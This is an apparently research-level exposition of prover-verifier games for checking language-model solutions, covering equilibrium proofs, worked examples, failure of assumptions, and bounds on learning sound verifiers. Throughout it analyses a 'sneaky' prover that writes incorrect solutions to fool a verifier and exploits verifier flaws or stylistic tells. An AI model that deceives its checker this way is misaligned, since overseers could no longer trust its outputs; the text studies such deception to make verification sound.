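In their printed proof, Kirchner and colleagues consider only a score of 0 here instead of any score below 1, which leaves out, for example, a verifier that gives the helpful solution 0.6. The omission is harmless because any positive loss is enough for the contradiction, and under squared error a score of 0.6 gives a loss of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Kim and Lee write the condition as "less than 1" in their version.

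Suppose instead that soundness fails, so that some incorrect solution z′ to a problem x has a positive score v′. The verifier's zero loss means that it judges whatever the sneaky prover actually sends, s*(x), correctly. That leaves two possibilities:

- s*(x) is incorrect and scores 0. Sending z′ would raise the prover's reward from r(0, 1) to r(v′, 1), by the score condition.
- s*(x) is correct and scores 1. Sending z′ would raise the reward from r(1, 0) to r(v′, 1), by the alignment condition.

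In both cases the sneaky prover could do better, so the strategies were not in equilibrium. This completes the proof.

The soundness argument is more careful here than in the yes-or-no game. There, Anil and colleagues inferred from the existence of a deceptive policy that the verifier's loss must be positive, but a prover whose average loss was already infinite had no reason to use the deception. Here, the rewards are finite, so a gain on one problem always raises the average. Suppose a problem comes up once in a thousand times, the verifier fully accepts one incorrect solution to it, and the reward for role-aligned solutions is 1 + v. Finding that solution raises the prover's average reward by only ½ × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0005, but a prover that passes it up is still not playing a best response.

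### One problem with four solutions

Take the problem about pens again, where a pack of three costs £2 and the question is what twelve pens cost. Suppose that the prover can write only four solutions:

- A: "Twelve pens make four packs, and four times two is 8."
- B: "Twelve minus four is 8."
- C: "Twelve times two is 24."
- D: "Twelve pens make three packs, and three times two is 6."

Only the final answer determines correctness, so A and B count as correct and C and D as incorrect. The table uses squared error for the verifier's loss. The reward is 1 + v for role-aligned solutions and 0 for misaligned ones.

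| Verifier | Scores of A, B, C, D | Helpful prover's best response | Sneaky prover's best response | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every correct solution | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A or B | C or D | 0 |
| Accepts only A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | A | C or D | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0, 0, 0, 0 | A or B | C or D | 0.5 |
| Accepts A, B and C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | A or B | C | 0.5 |

The verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete. The helpful prover still sends a correct solution, because a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one would get 0. The verifier wrongly rejects the helpful prover's solution and correctly rejects the sneaky prover's, so its loss is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

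The verifier that accepts A, B and C is complete but not sound. A sneaky prover earns 2 from C, 1 from D and nothing from A or B, so it sends C, and the verifier's loss is again 0.5. A verifier that hedges by giving all four solutions a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, which is lower but still not zero.

The verifier that accepts every correct solution and the verifier that accepts only A both have zero loss, so both are equilibrium verifiers, and nothing in the game favours one over the other.

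The second half of the proof uses only the facts that, at equilibrium, the verifier has zero loss and the prover plays a best response. If a perfect classifier is available, both are also true of every Nash equilibrium, because a verifier with a positive loss could switch to that classifier. The coordination problem of the yes-or-no game therefore does not arise in this game when the players choose simultaneously.

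A bad equilibrium returns when the verifier has fewer options. Suppose the verifier can either accept only A or reject everything, and the helpful prover is sending B. Accepting A wouldn't reduce the verifier's loss, because nobody is sending A. The prover has no reason to switch to A either, because the verifier is rejecting everything. Neither changes strategy, so the loss stays at 0.5. If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting A. The helpful prover then sends A, and the loss falls to zero.

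If the prover leads, the equilibrium may not be sound even when the verifier could choose a perfect classifier. Once the prover has committed to sending A and C, the verifier only has to judge those two correctly, so it can accept D without penalty.

### Correct solutions that an equilibrium verifier rejects

The verifier that accepts only A wrongly rejects B, but this doesn't increase its loss because no prover sends B. The helpful prover receives 2 from A and only 1 from B, and the sneaky prover receives nothing from a correct solution. As Kim and Lee note in their proof, a verifier can have zero loss at equilibrium without being a perfect classifier.

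At equilibrium, the verifier must score every incorrect solution 0 and at least one correct solution to each problem 1. The other correct solutions can have any score. In the example, B could score 0.3 or 0.99 and the verifier would still have zero loss. Even if every score must be 0 or 1, the verifier can score a problem's k correct solutions in 2ᵏ − 1 ways at equilibrium, which is three ways for the pens problem and 1,023 for a problem with ten correct solutions.

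Therefore, if an equilibrium verifier accepts a solution, the final answer is right, whoever wrote the solution. But if it rejects a solution written by a person or a different model, the solution may be wrong, or it may be correct but of a kind that the helpful prover doesn't use.

A verifier that accepts only B, the correct solution that is worse for a reader, can also be in equilibrium. The helpful prover would then always send "Twelve minus four is 8", and the verifier would reject the sensible explanation in A. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility. The theorem ensures that the two players agree on some way of presenting correct answers, but not that a person could follow it.

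However, this freedom helps a weak verifier, which can accept only solutions written in short steps it can check, as long as each problem has a correct solution in that form. A verifier that had to accept every correct solution would also have to accept B and any other nonsense that ends in the right number, which it could hardly do without already knowing the answer.

A further role for the prover could remove the freedom. If the prover were sometimes rewarded for correct solutions with low scores, it would send B to the verifier that accepts only A, and only a verifier that accepts every correct solution would have zero loss. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a related game, in which a searcher supplies evidence and a generator either answers from it or abstains. The sneaky searcher looks for evidence that is sufficient but so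 difficult that the generator wrongly abstains. In a special case that the paper solves, the helpful searcher always picks the easiest sufficient evidence and the sneaky one picks the hardest. Without the sneaky searcher, the equilibrium becomes trivial and involves only easy evidence.

Kim and Lee have a different objection to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness. They consider it unnatural to require correct answers to every problem, because a model can realistically give checkable solutions to some problems and wrong answers to others. In the proof, the prover's perfect accuracy follows from the alignment condition and the assumption that the prover can produce a correct solution to any problem, and does not depend on checking.

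### Why ties do no harm

The table has several ties. For example, a sneaky prover facing a sound verifier earns the same from C as from D. The inspector's payoff depended on how an indifferent contractor broke the tie, but ties have no such effect here.

The helpful prover's best responses to a problem are the correct solutions with the highest score. If several are tied, they all have the same score and the same correctness, and the verifier's loss depends on nothing else. The same is true of the sneaky prover, whose best responses are the incorrect solutions with the highest score. Let m₁(x) be the highest score that the verifier gives to any correct solution of x, and m₀(x) the highest that it gives to any incorrect one. (There is always a highest score if the number of possible solutions is finite, as it is for texts of limited length.) However the prover breaks its ties, the verifier's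 loss is

L_V = ½ E[ l(m₁(x), 1) + l(m₀(x), 0) ]

The formula also gives a shorter proof of the theorem. The loss is zero exactly when m₁(x) = 1 and m₀(x) = 0 for every problem, which means that some correct solution scores 1 and every incorrect solution scores 0. Among incorrect solutions, only the highest score affects the loss. If a problem has a million incorrect solutions and the verifier rejects all but one, its loss on that problem is the same as if it had accepted all million.

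The loss doesn't depend on how the prover breaks ties, so the theorem holds both under Conitzer's convention, which favours the leader, and under Hammond and Adam-Day's rule, which assumes the follower's response is the worst one for the leader. The theorem does rely on the strict inequality in the alignment condition. If a sneaky prover were indifferent between a rejected incorrect solution and a rejected correct one, it might send B to the verifier that accepts only A, resulting in a loss of 0.5.

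Ties are not usually harmless in games where a leader commits. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They consider games with finitely many moves, in which the leader may randomise and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a fixed move and unstable if it is a random mixture. The inspector's commitment to check half the time is unstable.

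This result does not apply to the prover-verifier game, because the game's payoffs are not random. Both players' payoffs depend on the same two quantities, the score and the correctness of the solution. Bulinski and colleagues point out that every such equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable. In a zero-sum game, whenever the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too. The verifier is likewise indifferent between the prover's best responses, although the two players' interests are only partly opposed.

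## What the theorem assumes and what fails without each assumption

The equilibrium theorem for written solutions makes four assumptions that may not hold in training. The verifier must be able to reach zero loss. The prover must be able to change its answer to one problem without changing the others. Every problem that matters must appear in training with a correct label. Both players must have reached the equilibrium exactly. The guarantee fails in a different way when each assumption is dropped. Even when all four hold, the guarantee covers only the final answer, not the reasoning.

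### A verifier with zero loss

The proof requires the verifier to have zero loss at equilibrium, which is possible only if some strategy in the verifier class has zero loss. Such a strategy must reject every incorrect solution, but it only has to accept at least one correct solution to each problem.

The pens problem had two correct solutions, A ("four packs, and four times two is 8") and B ("twelve minus four is 8"), and two incorrect ones, C and D. If a verifier can't tell A from C but can recognise B, it can accept B, reject the other three and have no loss. The assumption fails only when every correct solution looks the same to the verifier as some incorrect one.

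Now suppose this happens on 10% of problems, where a weak verifier has to give every solution the same score q. It judges the other 90% perfectly. The prover still sends correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role, because any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one. With the logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy), the verifier's total loss is

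0.1 × (−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q))

The verifier's loss is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069. The verifier has no better commitment, so this is an equilibrium. But on the affected problems, the verifier scores both correct and incorrect solutions ½, instead of 1 and 0 respectively, so it is neither complete nor sound there.

This is hard to detect from the loss. A verifier that guesses on a tenth of the problems has about the same loss, 0.07, as one that assigns a probability of 93% to the right verdict on every problem.

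A designer who worries more about false acceptances can weight them w times as heavily. The verifier then minimises −½ ln q − ½w ln(1 − q) on the affected problems, which gives a score of q = 1/(1 + w). The score is 0.1 for w = 9 and 0.01 for w = 99. Correct and incorrect solutions both score close to zero when w is large, so the weighting improves soundness only by giving up completeness.

When zero loss is possible, every loss function that the theorem allows leads to the same conclusion, but on the affected problems the choice matters. The absolute error |v − c| gives a total loss of 0.05 for every score q. If false acceptances count even slightly more than false rejections, the best score is 0, and the verifier rejects every solution to a tenth of the problems.

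Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that verification may be impossible if the verifier is not capable enough. Changing the prover's reward would not help in that case, because the problem is the verifier's limited ability to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### A prover that can change a single answer

The proof rules out a flaw in the verifier by changing the prover's solution to one problem and leaving its other solutions alone. A prover that can use every mapping from problems to solutions can always make this change. A language model produces all its solutions with the same weights, so changing one solution may change others. Kirchner and colleagues note that language models cover only a subset of all mappings, so their experiments don't match the theorem's assumptions exactly.

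A small example shows how much depends on this. Let the reward be v for a role-aligned solution with score v and −1 for a misaligned one, which meets both of the theorem's conditions. The verifier accepts a correct solution to every problem, but on 10% of problems it also gives one incorrect solution a score of 1. The helpful prover sends the correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, the prover has only two policies available:

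| Sneaky policy | Flawed 10% of problems | Other 90% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the flaw | Incorrect and accepted: 1 | Correct: −1 | −0.8 |
| Always be wrong | Incorrect and rejected: 0 | Incorrect and rejected: 0 | 0 |

The prover's best response is to always submit incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects. The verifier correctly judges every solution it receives, so its loss is zero and the strategies form an equilibrium. Soundness still fails, even if it is required only against these two policies, because one of them gets incorrect solutions accepted.

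A policy that exploited the flaw and gave incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects on the other problems would earn 0.1. It would be the best response, and the flaw would show up in the verifier's loss. An unrestricted prover can always combine these two behaviors.

The theorem assumes that the prover can choose its solution to each problem independently of its solutions to the others. It can fail if writing a deceptive solution to one problem forces the prover to change its solution to another. The prover does not need to be able to write solutions of any length. Under a length limit, the theorem still covers all solutions of permitted length, as long as each problem has both a correct and an incorrect solution within the limit.

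Whether a restricted prover exploits a flaw also depends on the penalty for misaligned solutions. Suppose the penalty is c instead of 1, and a policy fools the verifier on a share p of problems and answers the rest correctly. Its reward is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the prover would exploit the flaw only if it covered more than half of the problems. With a penalty of 0.1, anything above 9.1% is enough, so the prover would exploit the flaw in the example. An unrestricted prover exploits every flaw regardless of the penalty.

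Completeness, as Kirchner and colleagues define it, also fails if the prover can't solve every problem. The strategies can still be in equilibrium, because a sound verifier rejects the incorrect solutions and has zero loss. This failure is less dangerous than a loss of soundness, because the user receives a rejected solution rather than an incorrect one that the verifier accepted.

### Problems that come up and labels that are right

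The verifier's loss is an average over problems, so a problem with probability zero has no effect on it. The verifier could accept every solution to such a problem and still be in equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to problems with positive probability.

If training uses a fixed list of problems, only those problems have positive probability, and the theorem doesn't address whether the verifier's soundness generalises to new ones. Even when training draws new problems each time, it can miss rare ones. A problem with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, and if it doesn't appear, the prover can't reveal a flaw in how the verifier judges it.

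The theorem also takes the labels as given. Suppose the answer key wrongly gives £24 as the price of the twelve pens. Solution C, "Twelve times two is 24", then counts as correct, and A and B count as incorrect. An equilibrium verifier accepts C and rejects A and B, even though A and B have the right price. The verifier is still complete and sound with respect to the key, and its loss is zero, so nothing in the game reveals the mistake.

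Random errors have a different effect. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.05, independently each time a solution appears. No verifier can then have zero loss. The logarithmic loss is lowest, at about 0.20, when correct solutions score 0.95 and incorrect ones score 0.05. This is almost three times the weak verifier's loss, but a threshold of one half still separates every correct solution from every incorrect one.

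A wrong entry in an answer key is a consistent error because it gives the same wrong label every time. But a verifier that can't memorise individual problems may be unable to distinguish wrong entries from correct ones. If so, scattered errors in the key affect it much as random errors would.

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to a set of school mathematics problems, and they acknowledge that some of the added answers may be wrong. In a preliminary analysis, they found no significant difference in test accuracy between verifiers trained on synthetic problems and verifiers trained on real ones. This is some evidence that any errors did little damage on average, but the verifier could still have learned to accept wrong answers on a few problems without much effect on its average accuracy.

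### A right answer with bad reasoning

Even with perfect labels, an equilibrium verifier may accept solution B, which gets the right price by subtracting four from the number of pens. A reader who reused that method for eighteen pens would get £14 instead of the correct £12.

A verifier that can solve the problem itself doesn't need to read the reasoning. It can work out that the answer is 8 and look only at the last number in each solution. A verifier that checks each step also has zero loss, so the game doesn't favor it.

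The difference between solving and checking matters on problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. A useful verifier must be able to check answers that it can't find itself. The theorem requires that the verifier can check answers, but not that it is unable to find them.

For some problems, this range is easy to find. Anil and colleagues give the example of subset sum, the task of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. As with divisors, a solution is much easier to check than to find. School mathematics has no such clear gap, and Kirchner and colleagues got poorly legible solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover.

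An alternative is to define correctness by the steps instead of the answer. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that read a problem and the steps so far and decide whether the latest step follows. (A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer.) The verifier accepts a solution if it accepts every step, and otherwise reports the first step it rejects. It would reject "Twelve pens make three packs" at the first step and "Twelve pens make four packs, and four times two is 6" at the second.

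If a perfect verifier of this kind accepts a solution, the reasoning is correct, but it may not reach an answer. A solution that lists true facts about pens and never reaches a price would pass, unless the people who label the steps also require progress toward the answer. These labels also cost more than labels for final answers, because a program can compare a final answer with a key, but finding the first faulty step usually takes an expert.

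### When the loss is small but not zero

Training rarely ends at exactly zero loss. If the prover is unrestricted and plays a best response, a small loss still gives a useful guarantee.

Let the verifier's loss be the absolute error |v − c|. As before, m₁(x) is the highest score of any correct solution to problem x, and m₀(x) is the highest score of any incorrect one. A best-responding prover sends solutions with these scores, so the verifier's expected loss is ½E[(1 − m₁(x)) + m₀(x)]. Suppose this expected loss is at most e, and let p be the share of problems on which some incorrect solution scores at least ½.

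1. Neither term in the loss can be negative, so E[m₀(x)] is at most 2e.
2. The problems counted in p contribute at least ½p to E[m₀(x)], so ½p is at most 2e.
3. Therefore p is at most 4e.

With a loss of 0.01, at most 4% of problems have an incorrect solution that scores one half or more, however many incorrect solutions each problem has. The bound can't be improved in general, because if the highest incorrect score is exactly one half on 4% of problems and the verifier is perfect otherwise, the loss is ½ × 0.04 × ½ = 0.01.

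The same 4% limit also includes problems where completeness fails. If the best correct solution to a problem scores one half or less, the term 1 − m₁(x) is at least ½ and counts toward the same total of 2e. So on at least 96% of problems, some correct solution scores above one half and every incorrect one scores below it.

Other loss functions change only the constant:

| Loss function | Largest possible p at loss e | At e = 0.01 |
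|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 4e | 4% |
| Logarithmic loss | 2e / ln 2, about 2.9e | 2.9% |
| Squared error | 8e | 8% |

The weak verifier above had a logarithmic loss of 0.069, so the bound is 20%. The true share is 10%, and the bound is twice as high because half of the loss came from underrating correct solutions.

The derivation assumes that the prover has found its best strategy, but not that the verifier has. If the prover hasn't, the guarantee fails. Suppose every problem has a million incorrect solutions, and the verifier rejects all of them except one, which it gives a score of 1. A prover that tries 1,000 incorrect solutions to each problem at random will find the exception on about 0.1% of problems. If the verifier makes no other mistakes, its measured loss is ½ × 0.001, or 0.0005. With that loss, the bound would imply that at most 0.2% of problems have a flaw. In fact all of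 them do, and the loss against a best-responding prover would be 0.5.

The bound can allow for an imperfect prover if its shortfall in reward is known. Suppose the reward is 1 + v for role-aligned solutions and 0 for misaligned ones, and let δ be the amount by which the prover's average reward falls short of the best possible. If the sneaky prover sends an incorrect solution with score u, the verifier's loss on it is u and the prover's reward falls short by m₀(x) − u. If it sends a correct solution, its reward falls short by 1 + m₀(x). In both cases, m₀(x) is at most the verifier's loss plus the shortfall in reward. Each role has weight one half, so E[m₀(x)] is at most 2e + 2δ, and p is at most 4(e + δ).

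A researcher can measure e but usually not δ, because finding the best possible reward would mean finding the verifier's worst mistakes. In the example with a million solutions, δ is almost 0.5, so the corrected bound is about 200% and rules out nothing.

Written solutions, like the messages in the yes-or-no game, can also contain a "tell". Kirchner and colleagues warn that if the sneaky prover's solutions share a style, the verifier may learn to detect the style instead of the errors. Its loss will then be low until a prover writes incorrect solutions in the helpful prover's style.

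Neither theorem gives a way to tell whether training has reached the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues have no formal guarantee of finding it efficiently with neural networks. Anil and colleagues leave approximate equilibria to future work and warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

### What it takes to learn a sound verifier

The theorem assumes that the verifier knows the loss from each commitment and chooses the one with the lowest loss. A real verifier has to learn a good strategy from labelled examples. Two papers on step-by-step verifiers work out how many examples or mistakes this can take. Both still assume that a perfect verifier exists among the candidates.

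In the easiest case, which Balcan and colleagues call simple verification, all solutions come from one fixed distribution. Let H be the set of candidate verifiers and |H| its size. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labelled solutions it has seen. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that learning fails, it needs (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) labelled solutions. For 1,024 candidates, 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 993 solutions.

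This is only accuracy on average, and it fails once the prover reacts to the verdicts. A prover that keeps replacing rejected steps until something passes no longer draws its solutions from the original distribution.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also study what they call trustable verifiers, which must reject every faulty solution to most problems. The number of training problems needed then depends on what the learner sees. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, the learner can treat any other step as an error. The formula for the number of problems needed is then the same as before, so about 993 are again enough.

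Learning a verifier is much harder when a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random. An unfamiliar solution may be wrong, or it may be a correct one that the learner hasn't seen. The safe policy is to accept a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. The perfect verifier always fits the data, so this policy never accepts a faulty solution. But the number of examples it needs to accept most correct solutions grows in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|, instead of its logarithm.

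*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The learner faces an arbitrary sequence of problems and solutions, which an adversary may choose. In each round, the learner names the first faulty step or says that there is none, and an expert then reveals the answer. The learner makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late or misses the fault, and a completeness mistake if it names a step too early.

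If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each mistake may eliminate only one candidate, so the learner may make up to |H| − 1 mistakes, which is 1,023 in this example.

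In the worst case, there are 1,024 possible solutions, exactly one is wrong, and each candidate rejects a different one. A perfectly sound learner may have to reject all 1,023 correct solutions before it can identify the wrong one. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept every solution until it accepts the wrong one. The expert's correction then identifies the right candidate, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

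Balcan and colleagues describe the general trade-off with a number they call the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, adapted from an older measure in online learning. An adversary presents partial solutions one at a time and always reveals the opposite of the learner's verdict. If the learner accepts the latest step, the step is wrong and the learner has made a soundness mistake; if it rejects the step, the step is right and it has made a completeness mistake. The adversary's answers must fit at least one candidate.

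The possible courses of this game form a tree. For a budget of k soundness mistakes, the dimension is the largest m for which the adversary has a tree where every path with at most k soundness mistakes contains at least m mistakes in total. Balcan and colleagues prove that some learner keeps to the budget and never makes more than m mistakes, and that an adversary can force m mistakes on any deterministic learner that keeps to the budget. The optimal learner gives the verdict that, if wrong, would leave the easier remaining task.

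They also bound the dimension for any finite set of candidates. It is at most the largest m for which the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) to C(m, k + 1) add up to no more than |H|. For 1,024 candidates, this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Mistakes in total, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

Most of the cost of perfect soundness comes from ruling out the very first false acceptance.

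How much a limit on soundness mistakes raises the total number of mistakes also depends on the kind of verifier. In river-crossing puzzles, where unknown rules determine which moves are legal, a learner can start by allowing only the moves given in the problem and add each legal move that it wrongly rejects. It never accepts an illegal move, and it still makes at most the logarithm of |H| mistakes. By contrast, Balcan and colleagues describe an infinite class of geometric verifiers in d dimensions for which an adversary can force any number of mistakes if the learner is allowed fewer than d − 1 soundness mistakes. A learner allowed d − 1 soundness mistakes can keep its total to at most d − 1.

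The paper also considers fixed penalties for the two kinds of mistake in place of a budget. In the example with one wrong solution among n, the lowest total penalty a learner can guarantee is the smaller of the penalty for one soundness mistake and the penalty for n − 1 completeness mistakes. With 1,024 solutions, the learner should therefore accept everything if the penalty for a false acceptance is 1,000 times that for a false rejection, and reject everything unfamiliar if it is 2,000 times. The weight w on false acceptances led to a similar trade-off for the weak verifier, but that one was permanent because the verifier could never learn to tell the solutions apart.

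Under these bounds, a sneaky prover can succeed only a limited number of times, provided that an expert corrects the verifier after each success. But the bounds don't limit when the last mistake happens. A flaw that the prover doesn't find during training stays in the verifier and may cause a mistake later, when no expert is there to correct it. The bounds are also very large for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the majority rule guarantees at most 16 million mistakes, and the general bound for a perfectly sound learner is far larger. The true dimension of such a class may be much smaller than the number of settings suggests.

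Balcan and colleagues then use the learned verifier to improve a weak generator, the model that writes the steps. If a generator gets each step right with probability one half, its chance of completing ten correct steps may be as low as 1 in 1,024. With the verifier, it can retry each step until the verifier accepts, and output "I don't know" if none is accepted after a set number of attempts. In this example, the limit is 11 attempts per step if the allowance for failure is 5%.

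The rate of wrong solutions then depends only on soundness. If the learner makes at most M_s soundness mistakes and M_c completeness mistakes, and training aims for a combined error rate of ε, the system gives a wrong solution to at most a fraction εM_s/(M_s + M_c) of problems. With M_s = 1, M_c = 20 and ε = 0.21, the bound is 1%. Completeness mistakes mainly make the system answer "I don't know" more often. The generator may react to rejections while it works on a problem, but the theorem assumes that the way it reacts stays fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a prover that trains against the finished verifier.

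Even with a fixed generator, the verifier has to learn from solutions produced under its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so records of its work with the generator never include this behaviour. A verifier trained only on those records will make some early false rejections, which lead to wrong steps it has never seen. These steps have probability zero in the training data, like the problems that the equilibrium theorem has to exclude.

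A verifier trained on its own interactions can have a much lower soundness error than one trained on the perfect verifier's records. Let d be the VC dimension of the verifier class, a standard measure of how varied its verdicts can be, and m the number of training examples. A verifier trained on the perfect verifier's records either rejects a constant share of correct work or has a soundness error of at least order d/m. Training on its own interactions reduces the soundness error to order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, these errors are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

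## Randomised strategies and worst-case inputs

The theorem of Anil and colleagues assumes that at least one base verifier never makes a mistake. Hammond and Adam-Day drop this assumption in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (ICLR 2025). Their verifier may have to randomise and may make errors, and a proof system still counts as valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. They state in Proposition 7 that, under these looser conditions, being a verifier-led equilibrium of the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. They then change the losses and the number of messages to restore the link between equilibrium and validity.

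### A valid system that is not an equilibrium

The counterexample has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the correct label is "yes" for the odd ones. The prover has three policies:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Message under P1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Message under P2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Message under P3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier randomises over three base verifiers. V1 accepts the messages 1 and 2, V2 accepts 0 and 1, and V3 accepts everything. None is sound alone. For example, V1 accepts the message 2, which P2 sends for the input 2.

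Suppose the verifier plays V1 with probability 5/8 and V2 with probability 3/8. It then always accepts the message 1, accepts 0 with probability 3/8 and accepts 2 with probability 5/8. If the prover uses P1, the verifier always accepts both "yes" inputs, so the completeness error is 0. Under each of the three policies, the verifier accepts any "no" input with probability at most 5/8, so the soundness error is 5/8. The errors add up to 5/8, and the system is valid.

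It is not an equilibrium, because the prover does better with P2. Under P1, the prover sends 0 for the input 2, and the verifier accepts with probability 3/8. Under P2, the prover sends 2, and the probability rises to 5/8. If the inputs 0, 1 and 2 each come up 10% of the time and 3 comes up 70% of the time, switching to P2 lowers the prover's average logarithmic loss from 0.196 to 0.145.

The definition of a valid system doesn't restrict what the honest prover sends when the claim is false, but an equilibrium requires the prover to mislead as well as it can. This half of the proposition is fairly harmless, since the errors are still 0 and 5/8 after the switch.

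### An equilibrium that is not valid

The other half matters more because it concerns verifiers that training might produce. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that when the input 3 is common enough, the verifier will give up accuracy on the other inputs to get it right. By their argument, with the frequencies above, the prover would use P3 and the verifier would put 70% of its weight on V3, which accepts everything. The completeness error would be 0.7 and the soundness error 0.85.

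The strategies as printed don't lead to this equilibrium. All three base verifiers accept the message 1, and P2 sends that message for the input 3, so the prover prefers P2 to P3 unless V3 has all the weight. The verifier therefore does best by splitting its weight equally between V1 and V2. The errors are then 0 and 1/2, so the equilibrium of this game is valid after all.

The proposition is still true, as a different game shows. Suppose the prover can only report which input it has received, and the verifier sees only the report. The three base verifiers are now U1, U2 and U3:

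| Input | Correct label | Share of inputs | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First common input | No | 45% | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Second common input | No | 45% | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| First rare input | Yes | 5% | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Second rare input | No | 5% | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

U1 is right on both common inputs and wrong on both rare ones. U2 and U3 each make one mistake, on different common inputs. An equal mix of U2 and U3 always accepts the true claim and accepts each common false claim half the time. Its completeness error is 0 and its soundness error is 0.5, so it is valid.

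But the valid mix has an average logarithmic loss of 0.62. The verifier minimises the loss, at 0.26, by putting 80% of the weight on U1 and 10% on each of the others. It then rejects the common false claims with probability 0.9, but accepts the rare false claim with probability 0.8 and the rare true claim with probability only 0.2. Its worst-case soundness and completeness errors are therefore both 0.8. The only equilibrium is thus invalid, and the valid mix is not an equilibrium, which proves both halves of the proposition.

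### Losses built from the worst inputs

An average lets a verifier make up for disasters on rare inputs with good results on common ones. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base the losses on the worst input of each kind. Let w₁ be the highest probability of a wrong verdict on any "yes" input, and w₀ the highest on any "no" input. The losses are:

- Verifier: w₁ + w₀
- Prover: w₁ − w₀

The prover still argues for "yes" whatever the truth. It gains when the verifier accepts true claims more reliably (a lower w₁) or is easier to fool (a higher w₀). In the game with rare inputs, the verifier that favours U1 now has a loss of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, compared with 0.5 for the equal mix of U2 and U3. The verifier commits to the equal mix, and how often each input comes up no longer matters.

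The new game also allows several rounds of messages. The players take turns, and the verifier decides when to stop and give a verdict. Having several rounds lets the verifier ask questions that the prover can't foresee. If the prover could send only one message, the taster in the Coke and Pepsi test would have to name the drinks before the tester poured them.

In complexity theory the difference is large. With an unlimited prover and an efficient verifier that may randomise, the many-round game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, the class to which the 2021 game is limited, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

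### What Theorem 8 guarantees

Theorem 8 of Hammond and Adam-Day states that, for any decision problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-led equilibrium of the new game.

If the prover can choose its behaviour on each input separately, its best response minimises w₁ and maximises w₀. The minimum of w₁ is the verifier's completeness error with the best available prover, and the maximum of w₀ is its soundness error against the most deceptive one. A leading verifier's loss is therefore the sum of these two errors, which is as small as possible in an exact equilibrium.

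Valid systems only need a sum below 1, so most of them are not exact equilibria. The theorem deals with this by allowing each player to fall short of its best result by less than a stated tolerance:

- The prover's tolerance is 1 − m, where m is the smallest sum of errors in any valid system.
- The verifier's tolerance is 1 − M, where M is the smallest loss that the verifier can guarantee against every prover within the first tolerance.

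Both tolerances are chosen to put the cut-off at exactly 1. To show that an approximate equilibrium is valid, Hammond and Adam-Day suppose that its errors add up to 1 or more. The verifier could then improve by at least 1 − M, which contradicts the assumption that it was within tolerance. For the converse, they suppose that the prover in a valid system could improve by at least 1 − m. Its errors would then add up to at least m + (1 − m) = 1, so the system wouldn't be valid.

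The argument for the converse is incomplete because it checks only the prover's tolerance, which can be so wide that the verifier's condition fails. For example, a verifier that always accepts a true divisor, accepts any other number half the time and rejects silence has errors of 0 and 0.5, so it is valid. Since a perfect divisor check exists, m is 0 and the prover's tolerance is 1. A prover that sends a non-divisor for every false claim, but stays silent 90% of the time when it has a divisor, has a loss of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This is within tolerance of the best possible loss, −0.5. But the verifier's loss against this prover is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is above the cut-off, so the theorem's definition excludes a valid system.

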